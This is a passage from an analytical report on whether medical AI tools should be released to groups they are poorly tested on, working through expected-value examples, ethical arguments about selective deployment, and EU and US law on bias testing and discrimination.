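Release with monitoring does best because the tool is a good bet from the start and the service can drop it if it fails. Knowing whether the tool works raises the number of cases found each year by 80, from 740 to 820. Over ten years, release with monitoring would find 8,120 cases, studying first 8,080, and release without monitoring 7,400. In the long run, finding out whether the tool works matters much more than whether the study comes before or after release.

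This calculation treats a case missed because of the tool as no worse than one missed because the tool was unavailable. Many people would disagree, since they hold a doctor more responsible for causing harm than for failing to prevent it. Harm from a bad tool might also make people in the group distrust a later version that works. But a missed cancer is just as dangerous to the patient whether or not the tool caused the miss.

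Suppose each detection lost through the tool counts as two. A bad tool loses 200 cases a year that clinicians would have found, and there is a 40% chance that the tool is bad, so each year of use without knowing whether it is bad lowers the expected score by another 80 points. Studying first becomes the best option because it stays at 1,520, while release with monitoring falls to 1,480 and release without monitoring to 1,320. The ranking of studying first and release with monitoring changes when a lost detection counts as about 1.5.

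### What changes the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The totals are for two years, and the best option in each row is in bold.

| Assumption | Withhold | Release without monitoring | Study first | Release with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,400 | 1,480 | 1,520 | **1,560** |
| Losses through the tool count double | 1,400 | 1,320 | **1,520** | 1,480 |
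| Only a 40% chance that the tool is good | 1,400 | 1,320 | **1,480** | 1,440 |
| Clinicians already find 850 | 1,700 | 1,480 | **1,730** | 1,620 |
| Clinicians find only 400 | 800 | **1,480** | 1,140 | **1,480** |

The decision depends mostly on how many cases clinicians find without the tool. If they find 850 a year, the tool would find at most 50 more and might find 350 fewer, so the service should study it first. If they find only 400, even the bad version of the tool would find more, and a year's delay would leave 340 more cases undetected.

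The original example also assumes that monitoring will produce an answer within a year. If the chance of that were only 50%, the total for release with monitoring would fall to 1,520, the same as for studying first. Even 50% may be too high, given how slowly drug companies complete postapproval studies. A study before release can also stall, but the developer has a stronger reason to finish it if the tool can't be sold until the study is done.

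Monitoring sometimes needs only a few cases. If a tool has to find at least 15 of 20 cancers to stay in use, a tool that finds 90% of cancers on average would fail only about 1% of the time, and one that finds 50% would pass about 2% of the time. Distinguishing a tool that finds 72% from clinicians who find 70% takes far more cases, but choosing wrongly between them does much less harm.

Finding the cancers that the tool missed is harder. In routine use, doctors rarely biopsy a lesion the tool cleared, so a missed cancer may go undetected for months. Monitoring therefore has to include following up at least a random sample of people with negative results.

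As a middle course, the service could pilot the tool with a tenth of the group for the first year, with monitoring. The two-year total would then be 1,524, or 1,516 if losses through the tool counted double. Either figure is within four of the total for studying first. The pilot would include about 100 cancers, more than enough to tell the good version of the tool from the bad one.

The example leaves out false positives, which could reverse the result if the tool sent many healthy people for operations. It treats all cancers as equally dangerous, although finding a melanoma matters more than finding a slow-growing skin cancer. It also allows only two levels of performance, and ignores that clinicians and the tool might miss different cases and so do better together.

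Studies cost money too, and a planner can estimate beforehand whether one is worth it. Bilinski and colleagues did this for a COVID-19 vaccine trial, using deliberately cautious figures. They assumed that 5% of pregnant women would catch the virus, that 0.1% of those infected would die, and that the vaccine would prevent those deaths. If the trial led 250,000 more pregnant women to get vaccinated, it would save

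250,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 12.5 lives

US officials commonly value preventing a death at about $8 million, so this benefit would be worth $100 million, roughly the cost of a full set of trials. The 250,000 women account for only 7% of annual US births. An AI developer could make the same calculation for a study in an underrepresented group, and the study would usually cost much less than a drug trial.

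### How exclusion can perpetuate itself

A developer that withholds a tool from a group gets no data from that group's use of the tool, and without data it has no grounds to end the exclusion. Medical researchers face the same problem, which experts in *Lessons from PrEP* describe as a paradox of "needing evidence to gather evidence." Researchers have to show that a drug is likely to be safe in pregnancy before they can enroll pregnant women, but they would need to enroll them to find out.

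Evidence on the COVID-19 vaccines in pregnancy could accumulate because the FDA had not barred pregnant women from taking them, and many chose to. *Global research priorities for COVID-19 in maternal, reproductive and child health* reports that real-world data from more than 90,000 people allowed the CDC to announce in April 2021 that pregnant women could safely have the vaccines. Off-label prescribing can produce evidence in a similar way. If software refuses to run for a group, no evidence can come from this kind of use.

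But letting a group use a tool doesn't guarantee good data. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* explains that AI developers often treat untested patients as healthy. Suppose 100 people in a group have sepsis but doctors test only 60 of them. A tool flags 54 of those 60 and none of the other 40. If the untested patients are counted as healthy, the tool's sensitivity would appear to be 90%, when it is actually 54%.

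Separate studies can supply the missing evidence if the group has enough cases and researchers can establish the right answer without the tool. One good design is a silent trial, in which the software analyzes real patients' data but nobody treating them sees its results. Researchers later compare those results with the patients' confirmed diagnoses. A silent trial puts patients at little risk, but it can't show how doctors would respond to the tool's advice, so a monitored pilot is a sensible next step.

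How quickly this works depends on the disease. *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* discusses models for diabetic eye disease built with data from about 530 trial patients. At most five of them (fewer than 1%) were Native American or Alaskan, although the review puts the prevalence of type 2 diabetes among Native Americans as high as 49%. With so many Native American patients, researchers could fill that gap quickly if they had funding. Melanoma on very dark skin is so rare that even a well-funded study would need many hospitals, probably in several countries.

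A silent trial also requires people to be getting care already. According to the same review, 172 countries with a combined population of about 3.5 billion have no public collection of eye images. Some of their hospitals may have usable private records. Where there are none, researchers would first have to set up clinics or screening programs that can make reliable diagnoses.

### Where the alternative may be no care

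The case for early release is strongest where people have little chance of seeing a clinician. A tool that would be unacceptable in a Boston hospital might still help in a district with no dermatologist. Ochasi, Djiberou Mahamadou and Altman (2024) argue in *Justice in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence in Africa* that AI could widen access through remote consultation and diagnosis. They cite a WHO estimate that the world will be short of 18 million health workers by 2030, mostly in low- and middle-income countries.

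However, Ochasi and colleagues base their argument on need and don't measure what happened to patients who used such tools. They also warn that freely available models can carry over biases from training data in which people of European descent are overrepresented. A developer should therefore assume a higher chance of failure when it uses a model in a population very different from the one it was trained on, even though failure is easier to tolerate when the alternative is poor.

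A shortage of clinicians also limits how much good the tool can do, because somebody has to confirm its results and treat the disease. Suppose a program screens 10,000 people, of whom 50 have the disease, with a tool that has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The tool correctly flags 40 people and wrongly flags 995. If the only specialist can see 200 of these 1,035 people, chosen at random, the specialist will find about 8 of the 40 cases.

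That is far better than seeing 200 random members of the public, which would find one case. But only about 4% of the people the tool flags have the disease. If more than 4% of the patients who normally come to the specialist with symptoms have it, giving their appointments to people the tool flagged would reduce the number of cases found. Even where care is scarce, a false all-clear can also do harm by persuading someone with worrying symptoms not to make a long trip to a clinic.

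A similar question arises with language. For a Yoruba speaker who knows little English and lives far from a doctor, a model's advice should be compared with what the person could get from a pharmacist, a relative or a radio program. Anthropic's best model now does nearly as well on exam questions in Yoruba as in English, but exam scores don't measure whether its advice is better than those alternatives, and neither does a comparison with doctors in rich countries.

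Health services could find out which does more harm while they introduce a tool. Few can equip every clinic at once, so they could choose at random which clinics get the tool first and compare patients' results there with results at clinics still waiting. No clinic would have to wait longer than the rollout already required, and the health service could stop the rollout if patients at the first clinics did worse.

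## Is it fair to release a system only to the groups it is shown to work for?

It can be fair, provided the system would do the excluded group more harm than good, the group still gets good care without it, and the developer is working to include them. If the system would help the group, even if not as much as it helps others, excluding them is usually unfair. The exclusion should also be temporary, which is the hardest condition to meet. Since at least 2019, one skin-cancer app has carried a warning that people with the darkest skin should not use it, and the warning now covers a wider range of people.

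### The argument for selective deployment

Vandersluis and Savulescu begin their defense of selective deployment with the Cambridge breast cancer tool, which its developers offered only to women. Breast cancer kills almost 45,000 people a year in the US. Few of the patients are men, but men with the disease are 35% more likely to die of it than women are. They think it was fair to leave men out, for these reasons:

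- Women have a strong claim to a tool that can help them now.
- Withholding the tool from men leaves men's care as it was.
- A tool built on the few available records from men could have given men bad advice, and might have made the predictions for women less accurate.
- Waiting until the tool worked for men would have cost many women a benefit for the sake of a small number of men.

Their second case is a melanoma tool for people with lighter skin. It resembles the first, except that dark-skinned people have suffered historic injustice, including in medical research. They use DermAssist as the example. Nobody outside Google knows how well it works on dark skin, so they suppose that it helps light-skinned patients and harms dark-skinned ones by missing melanomas. They rule out releasing such a tool to everyone because that would sacrifice some patients' health for the benefit of others. The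 remaining options are delay and selective deployment.

A critic might compare selective deployment to an emergency room that turned dark-skinned patients away. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that a hospital can end that exclusion by changing its policy, whereas no policy can produce an accurate tool if the data don't exist. They admit that the distinction isn't sharp, because the data may be missing because researchers made too little effort to reach people. They also note that Google, unlike the Cambridge researchers, could probably afford representative data, but they set this aside by assuming that money could not solve the problem quickly. But if Google could have bought the data and chose not to, its position would be much closer to the hospital's.

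They also attach conditions. The excluded group must have access to other care. That care should become cheaper and easier to get, and the doctors who provide it should be better trained to examine diverse patients. The developer must explain why it has excluded the group and when it expects to include them, and must urgently collect the missing data. Regulators should check that the exclusion has a good scientific reason and that the work to end it is on schedule.

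Vandersluis and Savulescu require that the excluded group's care not get worse. Vandersluis and three machine-learning researchers later set a higher standard in *Generalization* (Goetz, Seedat and colleagues, 2024), where they say that developers should refer excluded patients to an expert clinician so that they get an equivalent standard of care. The difference matters for a group whose care is already poor, because leaving that care unchanged would satisfy the first standard but not the second.

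Vandersluis and Savulescu don't favor selective deployment in every case:

| Effect of the tool on the underrepresented group | What they favor |
|---|---|
| It helps the group overall, though less than it helps others | Release to everyone, with accuracy figures for each group |
| It does more harm than good, and the developer can reliably exclude the group | Selective deployment while the developer collects data |
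| It does more harm than good, and the developer can't reliably exclude the group | Delay until it works reasonably well for the group |

The table leaves out the most common situation, in which nobody knows whether the tool would help or harm the group. Their definition of selective deployment covers groups for whom a tool may perform "unpredictably", but they assume that it does harm when they argue against releasing it to everyone. When there is little evidence, the developer has to weigh the likely benefits and harms, as in the earlier example of a tool that might find more cancers than clinicians do, or fewer. Releasing the tool and monitoring it may then be fairer to the group than excluding them.

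### When every group gains, but unequally

*The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World* (Muyskens, Ballantyne, Savulescu and colleagues, 2024) applies the first row of the table to a real tool, software from Singapore that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, which can lead to blindness. The software detected 100% of the Chinese patients who needed a specialist, 99.3% of the Indian patients and 97.1% of the Malay patients. Malays were already worse off. They make up at least 20% of Singapore's diabetic patients but only 7.3% of those whom doctors refer to a specialist.

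The researchers estimate that the software could lower the Malay share of referrals from 7.3% to 7.1%, and still think Singapore should use it. If human graders detect 90% of cases in every group and the software detects 97% in Malays and 100% in everyone else, then for every 1,000 referrals today, Malay referrals would rise from 73 to about 79 and other referrals from 927 to 1,030, so more Malay patients would get treatment.

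This argument depends on how good the human graders are. Muyskens and colleagues say that graders' sensitivity can be as low as 90%, but also that it is roughly equal to the software's. If graders already detect 97% of cases in Malay patients, the software would offer those patients only quicker and cheaper screening.

The accuracy gap is also a small part of the problem. Closing it would add only about 2 Malay referrals to the 79, whereas getting 10% more Malay patients to attend screening would add about 8. Muyskens and colleagues recommend introducing the software alongside efforts to make screening more accessible to Malay patients, many of whom may not be able to afford time off work.

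### Would delay be fairer?

Delaying release treats every group the same, but the usual complaint is that it achieves equality by "levelling down", making some people worse off without making anyone better off. People who think inequality is bad in itself, whom Parfit (1997) considers in *Equality and Priority*, seem committed to saying that blinding everyone who can see would in one way be an improvement, since it would remove an inequality between the sighted and the blind.

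Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can agree that blinding people would be wrong. The objection is that there would be nothing good about it. Parfit thinks this objection has "great force" but is not decisive. He quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin, who accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. Temkin still wouldn't blind anybody, because equality isn't all that matters. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* also argues that egalitarians can resist the objection.

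Parfit describes an alternative, the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. This priority depends on how badly off people are, not on how they compare with others. He gives the analogy of people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. A large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh a small one to the worse off.

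Parfit borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a family with one healthy child and one with a painful disability must choose between moving to the city and moving to the suburbs. On some scale of well-being, the city would leave the disabled child at 10 instead of 9 and the healthy child at 20 instead of 25. The city is better only if a benefit to the disabled child counts for more than five times as much as the same benefit to the healthy one.

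Vandersluis and Savulescu apply the Priority View to melanoma. They accept that benefits to dark-skinned patients should count for more, but not so much more as to justify denying large benefits to the far greater number of light-skinned patients who get the disease.

However, delay would help the excluded group if it led the developer to finish a version for them sooner. Suppose a working tool would find 900 extra melanomas a year in light-skinned people and 30 in dark-skinned people, roughly in line with how common the disease is in each group. Suppose also that the developer would take six years to make the tool work on dark skin if it could sell to light-skinned people immediately, but only two if it couldn't sell to anyone until the tool worked for everyone. Delay would then mean missing 2 × 900 = 1,800 melanomas in light-skinned people and finding 4 × 30 = 120 more in dark-skinned people.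 Delay is better only if finding one melanoma in a dark-skinned person counts for more than finding 15 in light-skinned people.

The answer could be different for a disease that is common in the excluded group. If the system would find 800 extra cases a year in the majority and 200 in the excluded group, delay would miss 1,600 cases in the majority and find 800 in the excluded group. Delay would then be better if each case in the excluded group counted for more than two in the majority, a weighting that many people who give priority to the worse off would accept. Vandersluis and Savulescu themselves warn against extending their conclusions to common conditions such as diabetes, where developers have ample opportunity to collect data.

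It would be best to avoid having to choose between releasing a system only to some groups and withholding it from everyone. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls for "levelling up", which means improving a system for disadvantaged groups without arbitrarily harming others. It acknowledges that this can take time, money and new data, and isn't always possible.

### Does the majority really benefit?

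Delaying a tool's release does harm only if the tool would help the people it was built for. In *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*, Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024) respond to the case for selective deployment by questioning whether it would. Developers usually measure accuracy under the most favorable conditions a tool will ever face, so the benefit to the majority may be much smaller than it looks. Gallifant and colleagues recommend a silent trial in real clinics before active use, and argue that the debate over who should get a tool needs better evidence of this kind.

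*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* reports a test of ChatGPT and three skin apps on photographs of skin conditions. The correct diagnosis rate was 25.0% for skin types I and II and 18.4% for types V and VI. With only 34 images in each of these bands, the gap could easily be due to chance. Across all skin types, the apps recognized fewer than half of the malignant lesions as malignant. Restricting these apps to light-skinned users would have protected dark-skinned people from a bad product but still exposed light-skinned users to it.

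Vandersluis and Savulescu concede that their melanoma argument depends on DermAssist providing large benefits to light-skinned patients, benefits they call "postulated, but not proven". A developer who wants to exclude a group should therefore have to show that the tool helps the remaining users, not just that it is accurate for them.

### Does exclusion compound past injustice?

Past mistreatment is one reason for the lack of data on dark-skinned patients. Excluding them from a tool because of that lack can harm them further. Hellman (2020) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that we have a reason not to do something if it will compound an earlier injustice, and she distinguishes this from a duty to compensate victims. Vandersluis and Savulescu mostly offer compensation, such as easier access to doctors, which doesn't make it acceptable to add to the original wrong.

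But Hellman's principle supplies a reason that other reasons can outweigh, as Vandersluis and Savulescu show. Men of African descent are more likely than white men to get breast cancer. Anyone who would block a melanoma tool until it works for dark-skinned people would seemingly also have to withhold a breast cancer tool from women until it works for those men. This is a good argument against treating past injustice as decisive, but it doesn't show how much weight past injustice should have.

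Health services sometimes give up some total benefit for fairness. Heinrichs (2023), in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, describes a US policy for allocating kidneys that aimed to get as many healthy years as possible from each transplant, so it favored patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's. Because most donors were white, people of color got fewer transplants. A reformed policy gave less weight to matching, which reduced the total benefit but gave people of color a better chance of a kidney. This helped the disadvantaged patients directly, since a kidney can go to only one person. By contrast, withholding a melanoma tool from light-skinned people helps dark-skinned people only if it speeds up work on a tool for them.

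The injustice objection is a weak argument for delaying release but a strong one about who should pay. Parfit describes egalitarians who object to inequality only when it results from wrongdoing, so they don't consider an inequality unjust if nothing can be done about it. Their view would excuse a small research group that could not find enough male patients, but not a rich company that chose not to look for dark-skinned patients.

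Savulescu has since argued that critics of biased algorithms often demand too much. In *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025) say that people with power over others, such as regulators, may impose a moral demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. On this view, a regulator shouldn't condemn a system just because it widens a gap, since people reasonably disagree about whether inequality is unjust in itself. But this standard favors whoever a rule would burden, even though excluded patients can object to going without more data as reasonably as developers can object to paying for it.

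### Will the exclusion end?

Selective deployment could reward developers for ignoring small groups. Vandersluis and Savulescu admit that a company could build a cheaper version for the majority and make only "a vague promise of future versions" for everyone else. The objection is moral as well as practical, because the company would profit from a gap it could have prevented. They propose regulation, with government funding where collecting the data is unaffordable.

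Goetz and colleagues also suggest that excluded groups could benefit as "fast followers", who avoid the mistakes of the first release and get a better product later. They add that updating a system is fairly easy once it is in use. But an update for a new group still requires data from that group.

An exclusion can last for years, as it has with SkinVision, a phone app that tells users whether a mole needs a doctor's attention. SkinVision's *Instructions for use* (2019) and *Instructions for Use* (2023) both told people not to photograph spots that were close in color to the surrounding skin, such as those on skin types V and VI. By March 2026, SkinVision's *Instructions for Use* (2026) advised against using the app on skin types IV, V and VI, "due to camera limitations". They don't say when or how the company plans to end the exclusion.

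Meanwhile, the figures for everyone else improved. The 2023 instructions gave a specificity of 70% to 80% for clearly benign spots, and the 2026 instructions give 89% among the app's users, although the company may not have measured the two in the same way. The company may have widened the exclusion out of honest caution about weak evidence, but after seven years it excludes more people than it did at the start, which is the opposite of what Vandersluis and Savulescu intend.

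The reply to the incentive objection holds only if someone enforces the commitment. Drug and device companies often finish legally required studies late, so a developer's voluntary promise is probably even less reliable.

Some groups may be too small for any developer to include. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept this, and say the priority is then to protect these groups from unsafe results and have people provide their care instead. Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025), in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, replies that this care may get worse over time. If software takes over the common cases, doctors may lose the expertise that people with rare diseases still depend on. In the extreme case, a dermatologist who now sees 30 melanomas on light skin for every one on dark skin would have only the one on dark skin to learn from.

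This is a serious problem for the argument because exclusion could eventually harm a group whose care was unaffected at first. Feldblyum Le Blevennec concludes that health services must deliberately preserve human expertise. For example, dermatologists could continue to diagnose some ordinary cases without software. Groups with little political influence would also need attention. *Centering the marginalized* notes that a few rare diseases, such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, have celebrity support and effective campaigners, while most are neglected.

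### Telling people that a product isn't for them

An exclusion can be insulting even if it protects people. In *Ethical implications of artificial intelligence in skin cancer diagnostics*, Shah, Arecco and colleagues examined the apps SkinVision and Scanoma and warned that one app's exclusion of people with darker skin "risks perpetuating existing inequalities". Vandersluis and Savulescu think that an honest explanation protects people's dignity. It certainly helps, but "camera limitations" is an inadequate explanation if the real problem is that the company has too little evidence.

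Muyskens and colleagues consider a similar complaint about the Singapore software. They find it hard to see how a tool that helps Malay patients could disrespect them, and point out that pulse oximeters are also less accurate for some people. The first point is convincing, but it doesn't apply to people who are excluded, because they get no benefit. The comparison with oximeters is less convincing, since regulators and manufacturers took far too long to address that problem.

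It also matters how a developer decides whom to exclude. Goetz and colleagues think exclusion is easier to justify on biological grounds, such as sex, than on social ones, such as gender. Skin tone doesn't fit neatly into either category, because pigment affects how skin looks in a photograph and social history affects how many photographs there are of each skin tone. Software that abstains declines to assess individual images rather than excluding whole groups. But if it keeps referring the same people to a doctor, they may notice. It may also fail to recognize the images it should refer.

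A further safeguard is a right to appeal. Heinrichs summarizes Norman Daniels and James Sabin's well-known conditions for fair limits on health care. Decisions and the reasons for them must be public, the reasons must be ones that fair-minded people accept as relevant, people must be able to challenge the decisions, and someone must enforce these conditions. Vandersluis and Savulescu ask for published reasons and regulation but don't mention appeals. With a right to appeal, someone with type IV skin could ask what evidence led SkinVision to exclude them after 2023.

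### Could people decide for themselves?

The alternative, expedited deployment with disclosure, is to release the system to everyone, tell each group how well it works for them, and let people choose. This respects people's right to take risks with their own health. Someone who lives far from a dermatologist may sensibly prefer an uncertain tool to nothing, and a developer who withholds it makes that decision for them.

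This only works if people get useful information, and they rarely do. Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use (For Patients)* (2026) tells patients that the company tested DERM mainly on skin types I to IV and that people with other skin types should use it "with caution". The company's *Instructions for Use* (2026) for health professionals gives the same advice. Patients can't do much with this advice because it doesn't say how many people with darker skin took part in the testing or what caution would involve. SkinVision's instructions give accuracy only for users overall.

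Vandersluis and Savulescu propose giving people the sensitivity and specificity for their own group, an idea they say they are still researching. There seems to be no published study of whether patients make better decisions with these figures. They may not, because even accurate figures are easy to misread. Suppose an app has a specificity of 80% for everyone, but a sensitivity of 95% in group A and 70% in group B. Of every 1,000 spots that people check, 50 are cancer in group A and 5 in group B.

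| | Chance of cancer before using the app | Cancers missed per 1,000 spots | Healthy spots cleared per 1,000 | Chance of cancer after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 in 20 | 2.5 | 760 | 1 in 305 |
| Group B | 1 in 200 | 1.5 | 796 | About 1 in 530 |

After an all-clear, someone in group B is less likely to have cancer than someone in group A, even though the app detects only 70% of cancers in group B and 95% in group A. This is because cancer is rarer in group B. Most of the reassurance comes from that rarity and not from the app. Neither sensitivity nor the risk after an all-clear is enough on its own to judge how well the app works for a group.

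A clearer statement might be, "Of 20 people with skin like yours who had cancer, the app found the cancer in 14 and doctors found it in 17." It gives the comparison that matters and shows how little evidence there is. Before relying on such statements, developers should check whether members of the group who read them can tell when to see a doctor anyway.

Even good disclosure wouldn't solve every problem. ASDSA, which represents US dermatologic surgeons, warns that people without medical training may use a device to check a harmless spot, overlook a dangerous one and feel falsely reassured. It is also concerned about how well these devices work on skin types IV to VI. Gerdes (2025) argues that respecting patients' choices shouldn't mean leaving them to make complicated decisions alone. A doctor can help with those decisions, so disclosure is a better safeguard in a clinic than in a phone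 app.

People can't make an informed choice about a system if they don't know it is being used on them or can't refuse it. A patient may not know that a hospital's software has ranked them as low priority, and the police don't ask for consent from the people whose photos they search. In these cases, the organization using the software has to decide whether it works well enough for each group.

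## What does the law require, and what does it forbid?

Few laws require developers to show that an AI system works for each group before releasing it, and discrimination law can make it illegal to withhold the system from a group until they have that evidence. A developer can usually limit a medical product by age or sex if it has a clinical reason. Refusing a consumer service to people because of their race is generally unlawful in the US, the EU and the UK, and none of them has an explicit exception for when there is little evidence that the service works for that group. No court appears to have ruled on a company that excluded a racial group because nobody had tested its AI on them.

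### The EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's main demands for evidence apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, education and policing, as well as AI in products that need outside certification, such as most medical devices with AI. Developers of these systems must:

- use training and test data that are "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used (Article 10)
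- look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, correct them, and identify gaps in the data (Article 10)
- test the system against measures and thresholds that they set in advance (Article 9)
- tell the organizations that use the system, where appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups (Article 13)
- record its accuracy for those groups in technical documents that regulators can inspect (Annex IV).

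These rules are close to a gate, because a developer may not sell a high-risk system that breaks them. But the AI Act sets no minimum accuracy for each group and no minimum number of cases. The duties also concern the people on whom the developer intends the system to be used. A developer who excludes a group from the intended use therefore needs much less evidence about that group, so the Act leaves room for selective deployment.

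None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them:

| Rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data to detect bias | In force |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
| High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, lending and policing | Start on December 2, 2027 |
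| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Start on August 2, 2028 |

Under the rules for general-purpose models, developers must document how they looked for biases in their training data, where applicable, but they don't have to report how well the model works for each group.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Developers still have no official standard for how much data about a group makes a dataset "sufficiently representative".

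Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company could therefore release a skin-cancer app for consumers in July 2028 and avoid these duties as long as it made no significant design changes. EU medical device law would still apply to the app.

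### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A developer can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process data about people's race or health (including disability) unless they have a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent. This restriction doesn't cover age or sex, so results for those groups are legally easier to produce.

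Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation added to the AI Act, lets developers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is "strictly necessary". Previously, the Act gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems. The permission now also covers developers of other systems and the organizations that use them, but the regulation states that it doesn't oblige them to look for bias. The EU's data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 to keep the strict necessity test, according to the National Law Review.

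A developer that relies on Article 4a must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. It must secure the sensitive data, limit their reuse, record why it needed them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These conditions protect privacy, but they work poorly for small groups. A study of melanoma on very dark skin would need cases from many hospitals, which could not use Article 4a to share sensitive data. They would need another legal ground, such as consent. Deleting the data also makes it harder to test the next version of a system on the same cases.

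### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination, and a developer with little evidence about a group could face a claim of either. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race. Disparate impact means applying the same practice to everyone when that practice disproportionately harms one group and the organization either can't justify it or could have used a less harmful alternative.

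Suppose a clinic has a skin-cancer app that nobody has tested on dark skin. If the clinic refuses to use the app on Black patients, those patients might claim disparate treatment. If the clinic uses the app on everyone and it misses more cancers in Black patients, those patients might claim disparate impact, where the law allows such claims.

Disparate treatment is usually harder to defend. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a battery maker had discriminated by sex when it barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, even though it meant to protect any children they might conceive. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more than men into a pension fund, even though women live longer on average. Both cases concern employment, so they don't settle how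 courts would treat an AI product, but they suggest that an accurate statistic about a group may not justify excluding its members.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, then decided to close its remaining disparate-impact cases by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money.

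These changes did not repeal any statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and workers can still sue. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed older job applicants to pursue a collective claim against Workday, whose software screens applications. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, the main law against race discrimination in federally funded programs, so people in those programs depend much more on the government to act.

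The retreat therefore changes developers' incentives. A company now runs less risk of federal action if it releases a system that works badly for a group, but its risk from openly excluding the group is about the same.

### The health-care rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the US health department bars hospitals, insurers and other covered organizations from discriminating through the tools they use to support clinical decisions. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

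The second duty suits a formula that adjusts a patient's kidney result for race. It is a poor fit for most of the systems in this report, which fail because a group was missing from the data, not because they use race as an input. A skin-cancer model, for example, takes a photograph and may have no input for race. The general ban still covers such a model, but a hospital that only checks its tools' lists of inputs could easily overlook the problem.

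The rule also applies to organizations that use a tool, but not to developers as such. The department can judge a hospital's efforts by considering the hospital's size, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, and what the developer told it about possible discrimination. This gives hospitals a reason to ask for results by group, but the rule doesn't require developers to have them. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's protections for gender identity but left the duties on decision tools in place for the other traits.

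### Colorado's shrinking law

Colorado came closer than most states to requiring evidence. Its 2024 law would have required companies to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care, and to assess a system's risks before using it. The Colorado General Assembly postponed the law, then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, in May 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

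Colorado's new law drops the impact assessments, the annual reviews and the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). Companies that use an AI system must instead tell people about it, explain decisions that go against them, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

Developers must disclose a system's "known limitations", including circumstances in which customers should not use it. If a developer knows that a system has never been tested on older people, that gap is arguably a known limitation. But the law doesn't explicitly include such gaps, and it doesn't require the testing.

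Existing discrimination law still applies, and courts must divide liability between the developer and the company using the system according to their fault. A developer is not liable when a customer uses the system in a way the developer did not intend, document or market. This gives developers a reason to write down which groups a system is not for, since an employer who ignored that statement could bear the liability alone. A company can't use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination onto the other party.

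Most of the medical systems in this report fall outside the new duties. The law exempts FDA-regulated devices from its disclosure rules, and it also exempts most health-care providers, except in their employment decisions. The exemptions don't list the law's liability section, but they do list definitions which that section relies on, so its effect on medical devices is unclear.

The law may also take effect without being enforced. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that requiring companies to mitigate algorithmic discrimination violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the 2024 law or any replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days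 after the state adopts its final rules to make that request.

On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to take effect in January. The attorney general has said enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding.

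Arnold & Porter explain that Connecticut's 2026 law lets courts count an employer's anti-bias testing in its favor, whereas Texas requires proof of intent in discrimination claims. The Texas approach gives companies little legal reason to look for failures they don't already know about.

### Rite Aid's untested face recognition

The clearest US example of a company getting into legal trouble for not testing is the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, it used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it had previously suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. When the software reported a match, employees might follow the customer, search them, tell them to leave or call the police.

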